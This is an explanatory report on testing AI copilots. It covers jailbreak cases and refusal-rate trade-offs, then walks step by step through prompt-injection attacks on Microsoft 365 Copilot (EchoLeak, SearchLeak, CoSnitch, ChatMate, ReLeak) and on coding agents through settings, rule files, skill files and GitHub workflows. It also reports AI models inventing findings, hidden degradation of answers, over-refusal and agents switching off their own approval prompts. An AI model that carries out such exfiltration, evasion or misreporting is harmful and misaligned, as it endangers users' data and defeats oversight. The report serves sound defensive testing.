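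Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. It based this figure on the speed and volume of the requests. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Outside experts doubted parts of this account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have broken into their systems. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. The figure for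 Claude's autonomy and the story of how the operators deceived it therefore come only from Anthropic, which sells the model. But the method doesn't depend on that figure. Kumar and Maple's experiment supports the same conclusion for testing, because the models they studied also refused harmful requests made directly and complied when the work was spread out.

### Measuring wrongful refusals as well

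A copilot that refused everything would pass any test made up only of jailbreaks, so a test must also measure wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests.

Anthropic does both for Claude Code. It uses 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware, and 61 prompts that the model should help with, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. It runs each prompt ten times, without the additional safeguards that a finished product may have. The system card for Opus 5 gives these results:

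| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests helped |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |

Sonnet 5 looks safest in the first column, but it failed to help with about one legitimate request in twelve. How much this matters depends on who uses the copilot. Suppose a company's programmers send 1,000 security-related requests, of which 10 are malicious. At the rates in the table, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 would each refuse about 9 of the 10, but Sonnet 5 would also fail to help with about 84 of the 990 legitimate requests, compared with about 2 for Opus 5. Anthropic's prompts are not a sample of normal use. But because legitimate requests will outnumber malicious ones in most companies, a small difference in the second column can affect far more people than a similar difference in the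 first.

Programmers who get too many refusals may also take their work to a tool the company hasn't approved, or describe every request as authorised testing. The second habit would make honest users look more like attackers.

The trade-off continues in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Models also rank differently from one product to another. When Anthropic gave models control of a computer's screen and command line, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the malicious tasks and Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%, whereas in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused more than Opus 5.

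A company that deploys a copilot can shift the balance itself through the system prompt. In Anthropic's general tests, Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 96.34% of harmful requests without a system prompt and to 98.54% with the one from its consumer chat product. Wrongful refusals rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. (The settings for the model's reasoning also differed slightly, so the system prompt may not explain the whole change.)

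Safeguards outside the model also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that Fable's classifiers will block some of them to keep a wider safety margin. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of the next version, Fable 5.2, and considers its safeguards just as robust. The drop in blocks alone cannot confirm that the safeguards are as robust, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers had started to miss harmful requests. To distinguish the two cases, a tester needs prompts that people have already labelled as legitimate or malicious.

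The most useful legitimate prompts closely resemble requests that the safeguards block. Opus 5's safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which software runs. Anthropic makes this distinction because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It acknowledges that some people have harmless reasons to examine a compiled program. A test should include a request of this kind, so that the company deploying the copilot knows which of its staff the rule will affect.

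Some refusals are also hidden from the user. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), Anthropic applied hidden restrictions to some requests about building advanced language models during the first two days of Fable 5's release in June. The model could perform worse on these requests without any warning to the user. Anthropic has since called this a mistake and now shows a message when it blocks a request. The article also reports that Mythos 5.2, with no such restriction involved, left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and difficult sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's spokesman suggested that complaints about unfinished tasks may come from excessive caution, as the model sometimes follows its own made-up rules too strictly. Searching the answers for phrases like "I can't help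 with that" would miss both problems, so for legitimate requests the tester has to check whether the copilot finished the work.

### When the user could simply go elsewhere

In January 2025, the security company Apex reported two ways around GitHub Copilot's restrictions. In its account, which CISO2CISO republished, a trivial change in wording made Copilot write attack code it had otherwise refused to write. The change nudged the model towards agreement, which fits what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. Apex also found that a user could reach the underlying OpenAI models directly by rerouting Copilot's traffic through a proxy server. The proxy method is not strictly a jailbreak, because the user bypasses the harness instead of using a prompt to overcome a refusal. A tester who only sends prompts would not find it.

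GitHub did not accept that these were vulnerabilities. Nelson reported in the news site Dark Reading that GitHub described the first as "off-topic chat responses" and treated the second as a form of abuse. This resembles a common objection to jailbreak testing, that a jailbroken copilot adds nothing because someone who wants a limerick or simple attack code can get it from a search engine or a less restricted model.

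The objection holds when the user gains only text that is easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak on four measures, the first of which is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools and abilities they already have. The others are how many different harmful tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A tester can estimate the first by giving the same task to a freely available model and comparing the results. The comparison should include the work saved as well as the information gained. GTG-1002 relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download and, if Anthropic's account is right, Claude saved it the labour of running them against many targets at once.

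A user who wants the company's data can't get it from another model, so they have to use the copilot. Suppose an employee has access to thousands of badly organised files, and the company has told its copilot not to compile information about colleagues' health. By jailbreaking the copilot, the employee could get in a minute a list they would never have put together by hand. The copilot's permission check would not prevent this, because the employee is allowed to open every file. If the company relies only on an instruction in the system prompt to prevent such lists, a jailbreak removes that protection and no other remains.

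The company also pays for the computing. Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot Jailbreak Vulnerability* reports that the proxy method gave access to premium models such as OpenAI's o1. The existence of other models does not protect the company in that case, because the user wants the expensive model without paying for it. An employee who gets a work copilot to do private jobs causes the same kind of loss on a smaller scale.

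A company can also be held liable for what its copilot produces. If someone uses the copilot to write malware or a defamatory message, the company may have to explain why it complied, and replying that another tool could have done the same will not help much. This applies even to jailbreaks that give the user no new capability, though the most likely result of most of those is embarrassment.

The objection is weakest for the most capable models. Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the general public but limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations it has vetted. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards would give an unvetted user some of the abilities Anthropic reserves for vetted ones. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many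 well-protected systems. As long as no freely available model can do the same, an attacker can't get this ability elsewhere, and a company that builds its copilot on a model this capable takes on a risk it would not have with a weaker one.

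## Listing the injection attacks on office copilots

An outsider who wants an employee's files can't log in to the system that holds them, so they have to get text into the copilot's input, make the model follow the instructions in it, and get the result out. Security researchers have published several attacks that do this to Microsoft's copilots, all using the same four steps.

### Four links and a test for each

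First, hostile content gets in, for instance as an email that the copilot retrieves. Then the model treats the content as an instruction, and the copilot gathers private data to carry it out. Finally, a route that the product permits, such as loading an image, takes the data to the attacker. (The chain puts the three parts of the lethal trifecta in order and adds the step at which the model obeys.)

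A tester can check each link separately:

| Link | Test |
|---|---|
| Hostile content gets in | Send a harmless, recognisable email from an outside account, ask the copilot ordinary questions, and record how often the email reaches the model |
| The model treats it as an instruction | Plant a harmless order, such as to end the answer with a certain word, in several styles of writing, and count how often the copilot follows it |
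| The copilot gathers private data | Put a fake secret in a test mailbox and check whether text from outside can make the copilot fetch it |
| A permitted route carries the data out | Have the app display prepared answers with links, images and files that point to the tester's own server, and log every request that arrives |

The last test doesn't need the model at all.

Separate tests are worth the trouble because an attack on the whole chain fails as soon as one link holds, and the tester then learns little about the others. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each link, each counted only among the attempts that got that far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile email reaches the model in 50% of attempts, the model obeys it in 40% of those, and the copilot finds the secret in 50% of those, but nothing can leave. The success rate is zero.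 If an update then opens a route that always works, the rate becomes

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 10%,

although neither the model nor the email has changed.

### EchoLeak, link by link

EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, the company's cofounder, told Fortune (2025) that his team had spent about three months reverse engineering the product. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account. CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711.

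EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim only has to use the product normally. The attacker emails an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, and displaying the answer sends some of that material to the attacker.

The email was easy to deliver because anyone can write to an employee, even though only employees can use the company's Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that spam filters would let the message through because it was plain text with no malware attached.

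Getting Copilot to retrieve the planted email was harder. Aim's researchers did not know how Copilot's search worked, so they assumed a common design, in which software turns each passage of text into a list of numbers that act as coordinates and retrieves the passages closest to the user's question. A short email occupies a single point, and few questions come near it. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many personnel matters, so that many questions would lie close to some part of it. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no rate. A retrieval test's result depends heavily on how well the tester's questions match the planted email, so the test should use questions that employees really ask.

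Microsoft's safeguard at the second link was a classifier meant to stop injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia thinks such an email is inherently hard to detect, though not impossible, and adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training a classifier. Office workers constantly email each other to ask for information, so a classifier strict enough to catch this message might also block a lot of legitimate mail.

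At the third link, the instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. None of the four safeguards he lists as bypassed acted at this point. Copilot's permission check could not help, because the employee was allowed to open the data. The attack could expose the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved for the conversation. That is less than everything the employee could open, but it may include the document they were asking about.

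Microsoft had two safeguards to stop the data from leaving. One was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, headings and images, and the filter caught links written the usual way but missed a less common form. An attacker could therefore put the stolen text inside the web address of a link in the answer, and the text would reach the attacker's server if the employee clicked. To remove the need for a click, the researchers used an image instead, which a browser loads automatically, and the filter missed that too.

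The other safeguard was a content security policy, which lists the sites the browser may load images from. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were, and some fetch a web address on request. The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that needed no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

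Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have led the employee back to the email. This display of sources is the fourth safeguard that Ravia lists, and an instruction in the email not to mention the email was enough to defeat it.

Microsoft took months to fix the flaw. According to Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, the company had a patch ready by April but delayed it after its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. It had first tried and failed to block the attack's pathways in each affected app. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June 2025.

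Reddy and Gujral also rate which defences would have stopped which step, but these ratings are predictions. They refer at one point to "our tests", but state in their limitations section that they ran no experiments and did not reproduce the attack.

### The disclosures of 2026

Four more named attacks on Microsoft's copilots became public between June and December 2026. CoSnitch affected the consumer edition, and the others affected Microsoft 365 Copilot.

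| Attack | Entry | User action needed | Route out | Reported | Fixed | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | An ordinary question | Image, fetched through Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot's search page | One click | Image, fetched through Bing | Not published | June 2026 | None reported |
| CoSnitch | Link to Copilot, or a web page | One click, or a request to summarise the page | Copilot's own tool for reading web pages | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | None seen by the discoverer |
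| ChatMate | Document | Uploading the document to Copilot | Connection from the computer beneath the code sandbox | February 2026 | April 2026 | None reported |
| ReLeak | Email | An ordinary request | Image through Bing, links in generated files, or the code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | None known to the discoverer |

The discoverers' reports are Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) and *CoSnitch* (2026), Lahav's *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026), and Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026). Some dates come from the press. TechRadar reported SearchLeak's patch, and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* gives the range of dates for the ReLeak attack. A Japanese article from Head Topics, *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*, gives ChatMate's dates.

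Everyone who discovered these flaws works for a company that sells security products. Lahav is at Rubrik and Simonovich is at Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. Ravia recommends Aim's own protection at the end of his report, and Varonis invites readers to book a demonstration. These companies gain if a flaw looks severe and existing defences look inadequate. Readers need not rely on the companies' word that the flaws existed, since Microsoft patched them and paid Rubrik a $48,000 reward, according to Head Topics.

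Severity is more open to dispute. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* traces the difference to the victim's click, which Microsoft counted as user interaction and the database did not. Neither score reflects what a particular company keeps in its mailboxes, so a tester has to judge severity from the map of the deployment.

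The named attacks are also only part of the list. For example, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26129* (2026) records a flaw from May that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The entry describes the flaw in one sentence, which is too little to build a test from. Any tester's list therefore over-represents cases whose mechanism has been published in full.

### Ordinary software flaws in the chain

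SearchLeak started with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained text for Copilot's search box, and Copilot ran that text as a prompt as soon as the page opened. The attacker's words reached the model as if the user had typed them. Training a model to prioritize its user's instructions over those in retrieved documents does not prevent this, because nothing in the input shows that the words came from someone else.

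The next two steps used older kinds of flaw. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answer into plain text, so that the browser would display it instead of running it. But the safeguard acted only when the answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by the time the safeguard removed it. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites and fetched the attacker's address to analyse the supposed image.

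As Varonis points out, the attack needed all three steps. A test of the model alone would have shown that it could put an image in an answer when a user asked, which is not a fault. A conventional test of the website might have revealed the race condition and the Bing service, but not a way for an outsider to get an image into the answer. Finding the attack required testing the model and the website together.

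ChatMate exploited a different part of the product. Microsoft 365 Copilot can write and run programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet, in a sandbox with no internet access. Lahav found that Copilot refused to run code that inspected its surroundings but would run the same code in compressed form when the request looked like a speed test. Copilot occasionally unpacked the code, examined it and declined to run it, so a tester could not have relied on a single attempt.

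Lahav reached the host computer from inside the sandbox by using a path traversal flaw, in which a program accepts a file path that leads outside the folder it should stay in. The flaw was in software that runs sandboxes on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Head Topics reports that the host computer could reach the internet, although the sandbox could not. In the demonstration, a person uploaded an ordinary-looking document and saw a harmless answer about it, while the attacker typed prompts into that person's Copilot from another screen and read the replies.

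This differs from the other attacks at the third link. The author of a hostile email has to decide in advance what to steal, whereas ChatMate's attacker could use each answer to choose the next question. Lahav calls it the first documented case of its kind but acknowledges that Reprompt, an earlier attack by Varonis, used a closely related loop in which a server sent follow-up instructions. Testers should therefore make some of the fake secrets in the mailbox harder to find than others, including some that only a series of questions would uncover.

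### One route closed, others open

More than a year after EchoLeak, Ravia's team, by then part of Cato Networks, published another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, called ReLeak. The second link failed in much the same way as before. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes the team's finding that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one "presented as a routine business requirement". A tester who planted only direct instructions would have concluded that the defence worked.

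Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three ways the ReLeak attack could send data out of Copilot, each of which worked independently. The first used an image that Bing fetched. In June, Microsoft had patched SearchLeak, an earlier attack that also used Bing. Cato reported ReLeak's flaws between late July and late August. Bing could still be used to send data out after the June patch, which may have fixed only the timing of the filter or one way of calling Bing.

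The second route began when Copilot created a file, such as a Word document or a PDF, with the stolen text in a link. A Microsoft service that processes new files in the background then visited the link. According to Punto Informatico, this could happen after the chat had ended. The browser's content security policy had no effect because the service made the request, not the browser. A tester who stops logging when the answer appears would miss that request.

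The third route also used the code sandbox, but without an escape to the host. Punto Informatico notes that Microsoft's documentation describes the sandbox as blocking outgoing network traffic. TechRadar explains that programs in the sandbox were set to send traffic through an intermediary, but Copilot could be instructed to remove those settings and connect directly. Such settings are a weak barrier when an attacker can influence the program that changes them. Testers should try to connect to their own server from inside the sandbox rather than rely on the documentation.

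Microsoft closed the sandbox route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. For nearly eight weeks after the first patch, an attacker could have used either of the other two routes. The copilot would have passed a retest on 18 September that repeated only the sandbox attack, even though it still followed instructions in hostile emails and could send data out through the other two routes.

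The same weakness can also exist in a related product. Varonis first used a link to run a prompt in Reprompt, its attack on the consumer Copilot, and was surprised that the technique also worked in the enterprise search. Varonis says Reprompt got past Copilot's protections "just by asking twice". A company with several copilots should try each known attack on all of them, and repeat the request within the same conversation.

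The researchers found one of CoSnitch's flaws by questioning Copilot itself. They asked why a link could not run a prompt automatically, and followed up each refusal with another question. While explaining why this was impossible, Copilot named an undocumented setting that allowed it. Models often invent technical details, so the researchers had to test the setting, and it worked. The method takes little effort, and testers can use it when mapping what a deployment exposes.

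### Memory poisoning

CoSnitch also included memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a copilot to save a planted instruction to its long-term memory so that the instruction affects later conversations. This attack can cause harm without sending any data out.

Varonis demonstrated this with a web page that looked like an ordinary article but contained text hidden from human readers. When the user asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot also read the hidden text and followed it, calling the tool that writes to memory. It then gave the user a normal summary. In one example, the planted memory concerned a known software vulnerability, which Copilot later described as posing no risk. An employee who relied on that answer might leave a system unpatched.

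Changing a password or ending all sessions does not remove the instruction, because it is stored in the user's data and the attacker no longer needs access to the account. Varonis calls the instruction permanent, although the user can delete it in the memory settings. Few people would think to look there after reading a summary that seemed fine. Varonis also claims that the change leaves no trace in the logs that security software examines, but Microsoft may have records that outsiders cannot see.

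A test of memory poisoning has to continue beyond the conversation where the copilot reads the hostile page. The tester records the contents of memory, asks the copilot to summarize the page, and then checks memory again. If something new appears, the tester starts a fresh conversation on the subject of the planted instruction and checks whether the answer changes. The tester also records whether the copilot asked the user before saving, since a confirmation prompt that shows the exact text would give an attentive user a chance to refuse it.

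A copilot might save the planted instruction to memory but later ignore it. This is a lesser failure, but a model update could make it serious while the instruction is still in memory. The tester should therefore report separately whether the copilot saved the instruction and whether it later affected an answer, and check that deleting the memory restores the original answer.

Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026) makes clear that CoSnitch affected people who used the consumer Copilot with personal accounts. Varonis nevertheless describes data theft from enterprises. An employee who connects a mailbox containing work email to a personal Copilot account could expose enterprise data, but the demonstration does not show that Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory had the same flaw.

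### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

None of the five attacks has a known victim. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak outside research. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

Microsoft's statement carries more weight than the other two because Microsoft runs the service and can search its records for requests that match the attack, while a discoverer usually sees only its own tests and its customers' systems. But Ravia, who repeats Microsoft's assurance, does not explain what Microsoft searched or how far back its records went.

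Public databases can make such a finding look firmer than it is. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes another injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and lists its exploitation as "none". The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that judgement on 16 March 2026, three days after the entry appeared, and a reader who consults the entry months later may mistake it for a current finding.

How much comfort to take from a lack of evidence depends on how likely an investigation would have been to find any. Suppose there was a 10% chance that someone used a flaw before the patch. If investigators would have detected 90% of such cases and found nothing, the chance that someone used it falls to

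(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If they would have detected only 10% of cases, it falls to 9.1%. The numbers are invented, but for anyone without Microsoft's records, these attacks are probably closer to this second case. EchoLeak's email kept Copilot from mentioning it in the answer, and the final request came through a Microsoft service. CoSnitch sent data out with the same tool that Copilot uses to read any web page.

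A company can reasonably take "no evidence" to mean that it has no specific reason to believe it lost data. The phrase doesn't mean that the flaw was hard to exploit or that nobody will use a similar one. The period at risk began when the vulnerable feature went into use, before Microsoft received the report. The discoverers' accounts of EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch don't include that start date.

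Finding such flaws may also be getting easier. Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot before they reported EchoLeak. For ReLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the team used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts. That work benefited Cato's customers and Microsoft, but criminals can use agents the same way and would have no reason to report what they found.

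## Listing the injection attacks on coding copilots

An injection can do more damage through a coding copilot than through an office copilot. A coding copilot runs commands on a programmer's computer, so an attacker who controls it can send data out directly instead of hiding it in an image. It often has access to passwords and tokens for other systems. It edits the project's files, including some that determine what it may do without asking. It also reads a lot of text by strangers, because most software projects use other people's packages and many accept bug reports from anyone.

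Testers therefore have to examine the computer as well as the chat. They need to know which commands ran, which files changed and which requests left the machine.

### An agent that could turn off its own approval prompts

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a security researcher's blog post, describes a flaw listed as CVE-2025-53773. In VS Code, Copilot's agent could create and change files in the open project without asking the user. These included the project's settings file, where one setting turned off every approval prompt. The setting was experimental but present in every normal installation. An instruction planted in a source file, an issue or a web page could get the agent to change the setting and then run any command. In the demonstration, the command opened the calculator, which researchers use as harmless proof that they could have run any program.

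Better training would have made this attack less likely but would not have fixed the flaw. A misbehaving model could still have removed the approval prompt that was meant to contain it.

The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking it, fixed it in its August updates. According to Maloyan and Namiot, the user now has to explicitly turn on automatic approval. The official record, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although the demonstration used VS Code. A company relying on the record alone could therefore have overlooked its VS Code installations.

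The same agent could write to other sensitive files, including those that define automatic tasks and MCP servers. Programmers often use several agents in one project, and Embrace The Red warns that one agent could rewrite another's configuration. A tester should list every file that changes what any agent on the machine may do, and ask the copilot to edit each one. This test needs no injection, because the harness should require approval wherever the request came from. The copilot passes if each file on disk stays the same until the user has seen and approved the exact change. The list needs updating with each release, because new features bring new settings.

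Actions that run without approval need a similar check. According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found that a VS Code tool for viewing local websites could load an outside site and silently send it an access token. VS Code now asks before the agent reads or writes anything outside the project, but that rule wouldn't have stopped the settings attack, because the settings file was inside the project. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledged that its coding assistants could run some search and print commands without confirmation, and that a malicious file could exploit this. The tester should ask what an attacker could achieve by choosing the arguments for each action on the automatic list.

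### Rule and skill files

A rule file tells a coding agent how to work on a project, such as how to name files and which libraries to use. Programmers often copy rule files from public collections, and agents load them as guidance from the project's owner. An agent therefore has more reason to obey an instruction planted in a rule file than the same instruction in a bug report.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, built a program called AIShellJack to test this. They made 314 payloads, covering 70 techniques, from a public library of commands that security teams use to imitate real attacks. They removed words that revealed a hostile purpose and presented each command as a debugging step. The program put a payload into a rule file, gave the assistant an ordinary coding task and recorded the commands the assistant ran.

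The success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. A later overview by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), lists the tested versions as Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The project's programming language made little difference. The assistants also solved problems for the attacker. When a payload told one to find cloud credentials, it started searching the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder to make it more efficient.

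These results are for products from mid-2025, with automatic execution switched on and the poisoned file already in the project. They show how often an assistant followed the injected instructions when nobody could block its commands. Approval prompts would probably have lowered the rates, but Liu and colleagues point out that an agent can also write the harmful command into a program that the developer runs later. A test with approval prompts switched on should therefore also check the code that the agent leaves behind.

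Results for newer agents vary widely. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026) tested skill files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of job. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, tried to carry out the planted harmful command in about 96% of runs, and Qwen Code did so in 72–74%. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 2% of all runs. When an attack failed without such a refusal, it was usually because the agent overlooked the planted step or mentioned it without committing to run it. A model that follows instructions more thoroughly might therefore be more vulnerable. The figure for Qwen Code is less certain, because the three language models that judged its runs agreed with each other no more often than they would by chance.

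On the other hand, Nakibly and Babo found that most of the current models they tested resisted real attacks from GitHub. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the legitimate task and pointed out the injection in 24 of 43 runs. Zhu and colleagues found with Codex that the user's task also affects the results. The studies delivered their attacks in different ways, and an agent that ignores a suspicious comment may still follow malicious instructions in a skill file. No single rate can therefore replace AIShellJack's for current products, and a tester needs a separate result for each injection point.

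Rule files can also do harm without mentioning a command. Coding models sometimes invent the name of a software package, and an attacker can publish malware under that name. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes a program that searches for rule-file text that makes models more likely to invent packages. Existing injection detectors did not reliably detect the resulting files. A tester can check for this attack by comparing every package the agent adds with the company's list of approved packages.

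Poisoned files of this kind are already in circulation. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 public skills. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account can publish a skill without review.

### Issues and pull requests that start a workflow

Many GitHub projects run an agent automatically when someone opens an issue or a pull request. GitHub starts a workflow on a temporary computer called a runner, and the agent labels the issue or reviews the proposed code. Nobody is there to decline a suspicious command, and the runner may hold access tokens for the project. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub in September 2026 that refer to Claude Code Action, Anthropic's agent for these workflows.

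Researchers tested eleven attacks on workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. For each run, their program created a real repository, started the real workflow, checked the result and deleted the repository. Some attacks put the instruction in the text of an issue or a pull request. Others added an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, to the proposed code. A workflow that reviews a pull request usually downloads the project with the proposed change included. The agent then loads the added file as if the project's owner had written it, which lets the author of the change give instructions to the agent reviewing it.

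| Model | Successful attacks through issue or pull request text | Successful attacks through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
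| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but only two resisted attacks in instruction files. In one comparison, the researchers tried to get three Gemini models to reveal a secret key by placing the same instruction in either the pull request's description or an instruction file. The attack failed in all five runs using the description and succeeded in all five using the instruction file. Testing only the description would have missed the vulnerability.

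In one instruction-file attack, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, and the instruction file included a claim that another team was responsible for reviewing that kind of code. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent but did not mention it when the file was present. The attack involved no command or stolen key. Testers can copy this design by submitting the same flawed code with and without the file.

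The researchers also compared their live results with the predictions of three simulators, which run an agent with imitation tools. Of 69 possible attack routes, 14 worked in live runs. AgentDojo classified 10 of these 14 as failures, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. One reason is that GitHub's standard download step leaves an access token on the runner's disk, and the simulated computers had no such token. The simulators were not built for this purpose, but a tester who used one to approve a workflow could easily miss a working attack.

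Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that fails in five out of five runs could still have a success rate of up to 43%. The nine models are also older than the five that Nakibly and Babo used, and the developers may have changed their workflows since hearing about the attacks.

Some of the remedies are easy to apply. Without defences, all nine attacks that arrived by pull request succeeded. Configuring the download step not to keep its access token stopped three of them and disrupted none of five ordinary reviews. When the researchers also restricted the agent's tools and removed Markdown files from the download, only two attacks still worked, but one of the ordinary reviews failed. All nine attacks came from strangers, so refusing to review strangers' pull requests stopped them all.

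A safeguard may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action ran terminal commands in a sandbox without access to secret keys, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could read a key from the runner's memory. The attack presented the task as a compliance review and had the model alter the key slightly so that GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise it. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it, by blocking access to the files concerned. A tester should place a fake key on the runner, try to reach it with each tool, and check for leaks of altered copies as well as the exact key.

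### GitLost and the reach of an access token

An agent that works on a public project may also have access to private ones. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets users describe an automated job in plain language for an agent to carry out. The researchers posted an issue that looked like a routine request in a public repository. The workflow started when someone assigned the issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The agent then read a file in a private repository of the same organisation and posted its contents in a public comment.

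Cross (2026), in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub*, reports that the agent refused an earlier version of the request but complied after the researchers added a single linking word. GitHub had several safeguards, including a sandbox and a scan of the agent's output, but the agent was using a permission it really had, since the workflow could read every repository in the organisation.

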